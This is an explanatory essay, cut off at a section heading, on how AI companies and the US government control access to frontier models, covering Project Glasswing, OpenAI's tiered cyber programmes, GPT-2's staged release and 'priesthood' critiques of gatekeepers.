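# Corporate and government control over access to powerful AI models: the problem of unaccountable gatekeepers

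## Who controls access to the most capable AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and decide who may use them, when, and on what terms. Since June 2026, the US government has taken part in some of those decisions. A gatekeeper is a company or government body that decides who may use a model. People disagree sharply about how much authority gatekeepers should have and who should be able to overrule them.

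In November 2026, for example, Anthropic sold two versions of the same underlying model on different terms. Anyone could pay for Claude Fable 5.2, but Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer blocks on work in cybersecurity and biology, was available only to customers who passed a verification programme for security teams or life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the price as $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent in and $40 per million returned. An organisation that belonged to neither group, or that Anthropic turned down, could not buy Mythos. On most work this made little difference, since Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, but it mattered for tasks that Fable's safeguards block.

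### Weights, hosted access and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell hosted access, in which customers send requests to servers run by the developer or its cloud partners and receive answers. Programs do this through an application programming interface (API). Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

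Customers who use a model hosted by its developer depend on that developer, which can read and filter their traffic, raise the price, retire the model or close their accounts. Mythos customers, for instance, must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications built on it faced costly migrations. A customer with the model's weights could have kept running the old version.

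Whoever holds a model's weights can do more than keep an old version. In a comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI (2024) listed among the benefits of open weights that academics can study a model's internals and that users can run the model on their own devices and modify it. One common modification is fine-tuning, or further training on one's own examples. When OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model in 2025, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, also cited customers who wanted to run models on their own premises with full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

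The same freedom lets a user strip out the safeguards. OpenAI's comment describes how the company worked with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If those hackers had held the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI. OpenAI earns its money from hosted access, so it has a reason to emphasize this example, but the technical point holds for any developer. Anyone who holds the weights is limited mostly by hardware. The largest models are expensive to run, and a small firm with a free copy may still have to rent someone else's servers.

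### Where a gatekeeper can refuse access

A developer can deny outsiders access to a model before it goes on sale by keeping it for internal deployment, meaning the company's own research, coding and other work. Ordinarily, nobody outside the company takes part in that decision. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that some staff at both companies doubt their strongest models are fit for release. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that account, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to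 prove hundreds of other results. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A developer can also use vetted access, releasing a model, or its riskier abilities, only to users it has approved. The company usually chooses these users, though in June 2026 US officials also had a say in who got OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Approval can have more than one level. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity defenders has a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, on a set of advanced security requests, the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%, the Blue version to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only the Red tier gets, to 95%. The Blue tier therefore gave defenders almost no extra help with these requests, presumably because the model still had its trained refusals after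 OpenAI removed the outer filters.

OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI first gave the model he was presenting to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, with wider access to follow, which favours these early users until others get access.

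A developer can also release a model to the public and filter what people ask of it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed classifiers (separate AI systems that check for misuse) between the user and the model. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice of the switch. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, but that average is a poor guide for biologists, because at launch the weaker model handled most requests on biology and chemistry. The classifiers also looked for distillation, the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic justified this on safety grounds, because the copy might lack safeguards, but it also protects the company's business.

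Filters can treat users differently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts the company has assessed as higher risk. The announcement mentions no way for account holders to contest that assessment. If none exists, they have no way to learn why a request was refused and have somebody review the refusal.

Governments can restrict access by a user's nationality or by where an organisation is based. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for all customers. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top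 models* describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 with US-based partners only. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* notes that those partners' overseas employees could also use the models.

Contract terms restrict people who already have access. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, it approved each customer's intended use, reviewed every application before launch, and reserved the right to end access for uses such as spam, harassment or covert political campaigning. The model's developer writes these terms and judges whether a customer has broken them.

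When a developer offers a model for open download, it decides about access only once. After that, nobody can refuse anyone the model or recall the copies. Some people therefore regard open weights as the cure for gatekeeping, while others regard them as the one kind of release that a developer cannot correct if it proves to be a mistake.

### From GPT-2 to the withheld models of 2026

The practice of withholding language models began with GPT-2, which would now seem weak. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the model had 1.5 billion weights and could write coherent paragraphs, but the company published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but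 it hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

In May OpenAI settled on two mechanisms for releasing GPT-2. It would publish larger and larger versions, leaving time after each to see how people used it, and it would share the biggest versions privately with partners. There were four partners, all research organisations. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, looked at how extremists might use the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University replicated it that month, though neither had a background in language modelling. OpenAI published the full weights in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

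People still argue about what that episode proved, and sceptics call it a publicity stunt over a harmless program. The nine quiet months don't quite settle the matter, because they could mean either that the model was harmless or that the delay was well managed, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. The replications are firmer evidence. They show that withholding a model delays access only until others can build the same thing, which took about half a year in this case. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release did little good for work so easy to replicate, but might matter as a precedent (quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*).

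In 2020, OpenAI dropped the idea of publishing weights in stages and moved to hosted access for GPT-3. It said that the API would fund research, that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model anyway, and that it could respond to misuse by changing or ending access. Because hosted access made sense both commercially and as a precaution, it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each motive influenced the decision. Access terms were unequal from early on. That September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while tens of thousands of others had applied to use the API.

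Over the next few years, according to The Decoder, the industry came to prefer testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, and Meta went further by releasing the weights of its LLaMA models. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to the partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Within days, OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to the most thoroughly verified defenders. Jack Clark, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to the public as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic.

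OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, one model size at a time, until the weights of every size were public. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead given access to one group of organisations after another. They have kept the weights, so they can still reverse any of these expansions.

### Market power, control of access and political power

Complaints about gatekeepers often treat three kinds of power as one, though each needs separate evidence. Market power is the ability to set prices without losing many customers to rivals. Control of access is the ability to decide who may use a model. Political power is the ability to shape what a state does, or to impose decisions on people who never agreed to deal with the company.

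The pricing of Anthropic's restricted models suggests that a company can control who buys a model without having free control over its price. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50 in June, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Only approved organisations could buy access throughout this period, yet the price fell by about two thirds, which one would not expect from a seller free to charge what it likes. Conversely, a dominant firm might overcharge every customer and turn nobody away.

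Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, and it argues that their owners lock developers in and steer what others can build. Those figures are relevant to market power, but they don't show how many people asked for a model and were refused, or whether the refusals were fair. More competition might lower prices further, but a security researcher in Nairobi could still be unable to get a model if several rival companies each reserve theirs for vetted partners.

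Control of access turns into political power when a government, or a large part of the public, needs a model and has no substitute for it. The closest case so far is Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by cancelling its contracts, and the dispute led to two lawsuits. The dispute and the June directive, which cut off every customer's access to two commercial models in one evening, suggest that in 2026 the American state still had more power than the companies when it chose to use it. It is less clear whether that would remain true if one company's internal models became far more capable than all others.

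### Five positions on who should decide

- Defenders of vetted access hold that some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone at once, and that the developer, who knows the model best, should choose careful users to have them first.
- Critics of the gatekeepers answer that this creates a priesthood, a small group with exclusive use of a powerful technology and sole authority over who else may use it, which will come to serve itself whatever its first intentions.
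- Advocates of open weights want capable models that anyone can download, study and run, along with publicly funded computing for research, so that nobody has to ask permission.
- Supporters of government control think that decisions bearing on national security belong to a state that answers to voters, and that no private company should make them alone.
- Those who would bind the gatekeepers accept that somebody must sometimes refuse access, and want public rules for doing it, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to an independent body.

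## The case for letting developers restrict access to vetted users

In computer security, the discovery of a flaw in a program usually helps attackers sooner than it helps defenders. An attacker can exploit the flaw immediately, while a defender has to confirm it, write and test a fix, publish the fix, and wait for everyone who runs the program to install it. If a new model makes flaws much easier to find and everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can exploit those flaws while defenders are still testing fixes. This is the main reason for giving such a model to defenders first.

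AI has also cut the time defenders have to install a patch once it is public. Attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw that was fixed. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand, who says AI can turn that comparison into a working attack in 30 minutes. In March, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, paused its scheme for open-source software because the maintainers could not keep up with the discoveries.

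Defenders of vetted access add that too much caution is easier to undo than too little. A developer that starts with fifty users can add more later, but it cannot recall published weights. They also point out that the developer is the first to know what a model can do, because it tests the model before outsiders use it. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing. A legislature could hardly have acted that fast, and would probably have had to rely on OpenAI's tests anyway.

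### From openness to structured access

The argument for restricting access predates the models it now applies to. In 2017, when the leading laboratories still published much of their research, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if they shared even more. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he concluded that openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but he worried about the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If every team has the same algorithms, the race will be close, and a leader who pauses will lose the lead. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A team that did this work in a close race might be overtaken by a less careful one.

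Bostrom also considered technologies that favour attack over defence. If an engineered microbe were cheap to make and extremely expensive to guard against, each additional independent group able to make it would raise the chance that someone released it. He said cyberwarfare might also turn out to favour attack.

Bostrom didn't consider this a decisive case for secrecy. He thought openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which is what critics of the gatekeepers fear today. His argument shows why a lead is useful to a careful developer, but the developer with the lead may not be careful.

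In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane responds to the general worry about misuse with a method for releasing models. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to stop the user from doing harm with the system or getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it.

Shevlane's central observation was that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the weights gives away both, while one who sells hosted access lets customers use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compared hosted access to issuing a keycard for certain rooms of a building.

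Shevlane argued that publishing only part of the information works badly, because any amount that allows good uses also allows bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it until they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane did not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, partly because people who downloaded the smaller versions could modify them freely.

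He saw that his proposal would give power to AI developers, who might decide badly or in their own commercial interest. His first reply was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. That answers the objection only where they have done so, and in 2026 the companies still wrote most of their own rules.

His other reply was that publishing a model distributes less power than people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. The gains may also go to those who are already powerful. He pointed out that an employee cannot turn an AI surveillance system on the boss. This is a good argument against assuming that open models automatically make people more equal. It is a weaker answer to someone a gatekeeper has refused, who can neither use the model nor control how others use it.

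### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, tested these ideas in practice. Its model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a general-purpose system whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

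One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

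Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use it for defensive work and, as far as they could, share what they learned with one another. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

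On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

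In August, Anthropic took Shevlane's separation a step further by letting customers benefit from the model without using it directly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Customers cannot ask for an attack on the same flaw.

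In October, Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points. Only organisations can apply. They must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, show evidence of their expertise, and limit access to 75 people.
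- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people per organisation. The US government takes part in the review. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. The company can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

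### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 rated high or critical.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Mythos Preview estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real, and 1,094 of those were serious. The model's severity ratings were therefore often too high, but few of the flaws it reported were false.

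Fixing the flaws went far more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 75 patches. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic public relations move, noted that almost nothing had been patched, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic says that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and the software industry has long waited about 90 days before publishing them. That is a sound reason for keeping any one flaw secret, but the secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check much of the evidence for the programme while Anthropic was deciding whom to admit.

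### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a wider group and relied more on checking identities. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April it set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Glasswing had about fifty partners. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company promised clear, objective criteria and wanted to automate the checks over time. OpenAI still decides who gets access, because it chooses the criteria, but applicants at least have some idea of what to prove.

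OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted different things. Anthropic at first withheld a whole model, including its uses outside security, while OpenAI's programme controlled which requests a model would fulfil. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for a working attack on a flaw that had been public since December. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the attack but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built a tool for running the attack on a live website. OpenAI said that this version was mainly more permissive and not much more capable.

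That difference narrowed over the summer. OpenAI had launched Daybreak in May to combine its models and security tools, and in August it divided access into the Blue and Red tiers. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, to be more willing to help and better at some specialised tasks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company used the model to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and reported them to Google. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. From September, individual members had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys.

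OpenAI, too, now reaches many customers through other firms. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, which use the models on their customers' behalf but may not pass on access. By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

### How much a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work and how long they have. In an invented example, defenders know of 1,000 flaws on the first day, attackers know of none, and defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every two months. That leaves 500 open flaws after two months, 250 after four and 125 after six. If a rival then releases an equally capable model to everyone, attackers can use it to look for the remaining 125.

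More generally, if defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerabilities every *h* months, and everyone has such a model after *L* months, the share still unpatched by then is (1/2)^(*L*/*h*). The table gives that share for a few cases.

| Time to patch half of the remaining flaws | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
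| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |

Only the ratio of the defenders' head start to the time they need to patch matters, so patching at half the speed does as much damage as halving the head start. A developer can lengthen the head start only by giving defenders the model earlier, because it can't control when rivals catch up. It has more influence over patching speed, for instance by paying for engineers to help software maintainers.

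Glasswing's figures for open-source software suggest slow patching. If Anthropic had reported all 530 serious flaws on launch day, 75 patches by 22 May would imply that defenders need almost seven months to fix half of them. This rough estimate may be too pessimistic, since many of the reports were probably recent and Anthropic says it missed some patches. But the proportion patched was no higher in early June, when the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes.

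Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws that have been patched. Companies repairing their own code move faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. The head start has probably been worth much more to these companies than to volunteers.

The calculation also assumes that attackers start with nothing. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and if he is right, attackers with a public model could have found many of the same flaws from the start. Anthropic concedes that public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but says they can't find the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete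 both of its simulated multistep attacks.

So the lag may be close to zero for finding ordinary flaws and considerably longer for turning flaws into attacks. In that case, the argument for a head start supports restricting help with attacks much more than restricting help with finding flaws. Both companies' current tiers roughly follow this distinction, but Anthropic's decision in April to withhold the whole model did not.

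### Safety or scarce computing power?

Some people suspected a simpler reason for the April restriction, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors this. The explanation is plausible, even though OpenAI is a direct competitor with an obvious interest in promoting it. Mythos Preview's list price was two and a half times that of Mythos 5 in June, as one might expect if the earlier model was expensive to run.

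Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, points to another economic problem. AI companies lose tens of billions of dollars building leading models, and others then distil the released models into cheap open ones. Keeping a model from the public makes it harder to copy, whatever the reason for restricting it. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson calls Anthropic's actions understandable but says that the way the company justifies them encourages cynics.

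Anthropic's sale of Fable 5 to the public in June provides some evidence about its motives. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, but with security work blocked. A shortage of computing power cannot explain that block, because questions about security take about as much computing power as other questions. Safety is the better explanation for the security restrictions from June onward.

Anthropic's motive is harder to determine for April and May. It said at launch that it wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything like Mythos, but a company waiting for more computing power could have said the same. Caution and a shortage of computing power may well both have played a part. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not one of the partners, wrote on launch day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds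 necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry did need time to prepare. If he was right, the restriction was justified even if it also suited Anthropic. The motive matters more for predicting what Anthropic will do when caution costs it money.

### Who got access first, and who did not

Both companies first gave access to large, established organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* lists Bank of America, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the members of Trusted Access in May. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, appear on both companies' early lists. Smaller firms that compete with them had to do without the best models or wait for approval.

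The companies reply that a fix in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. This is a good reason to give Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation access first. It is a weaker reason to include an investment bank, since fixes to its private code mostly protect the bank and its customers, and it does not justify giving some security vendors an advantage over others.

The later rules have only partly helped small firms. A testing firm without recognised credentials can now apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. These conditions make it harder for a criminal to get access through a shell company, but they also exclude honest firms in their first year.

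Many smaller defenders had no access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200, or roughly one in a thousand at most. OpenAI acknowledged in August that too many defenders still lacked access. Later that month it joined more than 100 companies in an open letter warning of a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put critical public services at severe risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026).

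A week after the letter, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water systems, power grids, local governments, community banks and others use Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the commitment is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use the credit within six months. If OpenAI's prices exceed its running costs, the commitment will cost it less than $1 billion, and it may gain long-term customers. The offer could still greatly help a town's water utility, especially since it includes training and technical support, which a utility without engineers may need to fix the flaws the model finds.

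The delay may itself have done some harm. When a large partner publishes a patch, attackers can study it and, if Anand is right, have a working attack within the hour. Customers who update immediately are safe, but a hospital or utility that installs updates twice a year may be in more danger than before, because a previously unknown flaw is now public. Supporters of vetted access can fairly answer that attackers would have found many of these flaws anyway once similar models spread. But that answer holds only if slow organisations get help before then, and OpenAI's large offer to them came in September, five months after the first partners started work.

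## The argument that gatekeepers become a priesthood

In the summer of 2026, a small firm that wanted OpenAI's least restricted security model had to apply and wait, and if OpenAI turned it down, it could not appeal to any outside body. Critics object to this dependence, and many would object even if OpenAI had chosen its first partners perfectly. They often call the companies a priesthood. The term is much older than today's models. In computing, it began as a complaint about the people who ran the machines. A leading scientist in nuclear energy used it to describe an institution he thought society would need.

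### The mainframe priesthood

In the winter of 1958–59, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had an IBM 704, a computer that cost several million dollars and filled a room. In *The Tech Model Railroad Club*, the opening chapter of *Hackers* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy describes how people used it. Even those with official clearance never touched the machine. They handed punched cards to an operator, one of a group known as the Priesthood, and waited hours or days for a printout. One wrong letter could crash the program and force them to start again.

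The operators had some reason to be strict, since the machine's parts could melt if the air conditioning failed. But Levy also describes how a student named Alan Kotok got around their rules. He hung about the computation centre late at night, befriended the operators and deferred to them enough that they eventually let him press a few buttons as a favour.

John Backus (1976), who led the IBM team behind the programming language Fortran, recalled that many programmers of the 1950s saw themselves as a priesthood "guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". He cited a 1954 account of professionals who opposed letting people use decimal numbers because they didn't want the uninitiated instructing the machine. Backus thought this attitude slowed the development of better programming tools. Fortran was such a tool, so he had a stake in the matter, but he was also describing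 his own profession.

Ted Nelson, in *Computer Lib / Dream Machines* (1974), made the complaint political. Experts in every field hoard knowledge, he wrote, and doctors and lawyers were no better than computer people. But everyone now had to deal with computers, which gave those who ran them a stranglehold on large organisations and government offices. Members of Congress were complaining that they couldn't get information held on computers. Nelson did not think computer people meant any harm. They had a complicated job and disliked interruptions, and he suspected that librarians would have behaved the same way. He still concluded that "guardianship of the computer can no longer be left to a priesthood".

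Nelson wanted to end the priesthood by explaining computers to everyone, but cheap hardware probably did more to end it. MIT had a few surplus machines that students could use directly, and by the end of the 1970s companies had sold hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Nelson's priests controlled a machine that few people understood, whereas anyone who can type can use a frontier model. Today's companies withhold the model itself, so teaching the public about AI will not remove their control, which will last until others can afford a comparable model.

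### Custodians of nuclear energy

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that some technologies needed a priesthood. His 1972 essay *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* said that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy, and in return society would have to stay vigilant and maintain its institutions for far longer than it was used to. He also wrote of a "military priesthood" that guarded against the accidental use of nuclear weapons. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Alvin Weinberg* credits him with coining the phrase "nuclear priesthood".

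Weinberg's reasoning was partly arithmetical. *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* started from an official estimate that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in any year. The owner of one reactor could accept that risk. But with 10,000 reactors in the world, the expected number of meltdowns would be 10,000 × 1/20,000 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years, and Weinberg doubted that the industry could survive meltdowns that frequent. The fear of giving everyone a dangerous AI capability rests on similar arithmetic, because a tiny chance that any one user will cause a disaster adds up over millions of users.

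Better engineering would reduce the risk, but Weinberg also wanted better custodians. He proposed putting a thousand American reactors on about 100 isolated sites, under wartime security, with a professional "cadre" of perhaps 200,000 people to run them. In *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) compared this cadre to the people who have maintained the Dutch dikes for about 1,000 years. He recalled that Hitler had also expected his Reich to last 1,000 years, and conceded that nobody could guarantee such permanence.

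Weinberg's plan and vetted access restrict different people. Weinberg admitted that his plan sacrificed freedom for order, but it would mainly restrict the custodians, while the public got electricity on ordinary terms. Under vetted access, the users have to prove their identity, accept monitoring or do without. Weinberg also thought that his system needed broad public consent, because an energy source that a third of the public feared or rejected would not survive. Anthropic did not ask the public before it chose the first Glasswing partners.

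The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis had a more general theory of such groups. In *Empire and Communications* (1950) and later work, he described "monopolies of knowledge", in which a ruling class keeps power by controlling an important means of communication. In ancient Egypt, for example, the script took so long to learn that few people other than priests and scribes could use it. Innis thought that these monopolies became rigid and lost touch with society, and that challenges to them tended to come from the margins. If AI follows this pattern, the gatekeepers may do a lot of damage but probably won't stay in control forever.

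### Howard and Konwinski on AI

One of the best-known versions of the argument as applied to AI is Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, opposed proposals to make developers get a licence before building or releasing powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee will have to stop the public from using models directly and leave them with a narrow service such as a chatbot.

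The developer's own staff would still have the full model. As AI became more powerful, their advantage would grow, and others would try harder to train a model of their own or steal one. Howard feared that humanity's most powerful technology would end up with those rich enough to build it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. He called this the Age of Dislightenment, because it would reverse the spread of knowledge and power that began with the Enlightenment.

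One step in this argument is weak, because a regulator can aim to make misuse rarer without demanding a guarantee against it, and could allow the public much more than a chatbot. Howard was right, though, that a gap could open between insiders and everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview while the public could not. Howard was warning about regulation, but Anthropic created this gap without any licensing law requiring it.

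*Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, endorsed the essay and suggested adding its point to a new model, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, of how quickly society should adopt a risky technology. The suggestion is fair, since a calculation that counts only the risk of accidents and misuse will tend to favour delay by ignoring what the people who control the technology might do in the meantime.

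Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, took up the argument in the summer of 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he sees why someone who fears this would want to centralise access. But he thinks the result is a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do leading work only if a few companies let them.

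Konwinski's main example is a policy that could silently weaken the model's answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic soon reversed it. Konwinski considers the decision bad, but to him it matters more that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. He thinks a company that controls a basic technology can start to see itself as the technology's governor. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he accepts that many people at the leading companies are thoughtful.

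Konwinski compares AI with the early internet. Telecom and computing companies had every reason to build a closed network, he says, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could connect to it and build on it. New companies could then start without permission. The comparison shows that a technology can stay open even when powerful companies would gain by closing it. But it leaves out a large difference in cost, since anyone can copy a communication protocol for free, while Konwinski puts the cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. This is why he proposes a well-funded research commons rather than simply asking the companies to stop restricting access.

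Konwinski also argues that keeping researchers away from the best models may leave dangerous errors undiscovered. Medicine and aviation improved because people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. This argument is stronger for research into why models misbehave than for a tool that writes working attacks, since a thief can use such a tool without helping anyone correct an error.

### Critics on the right and the left

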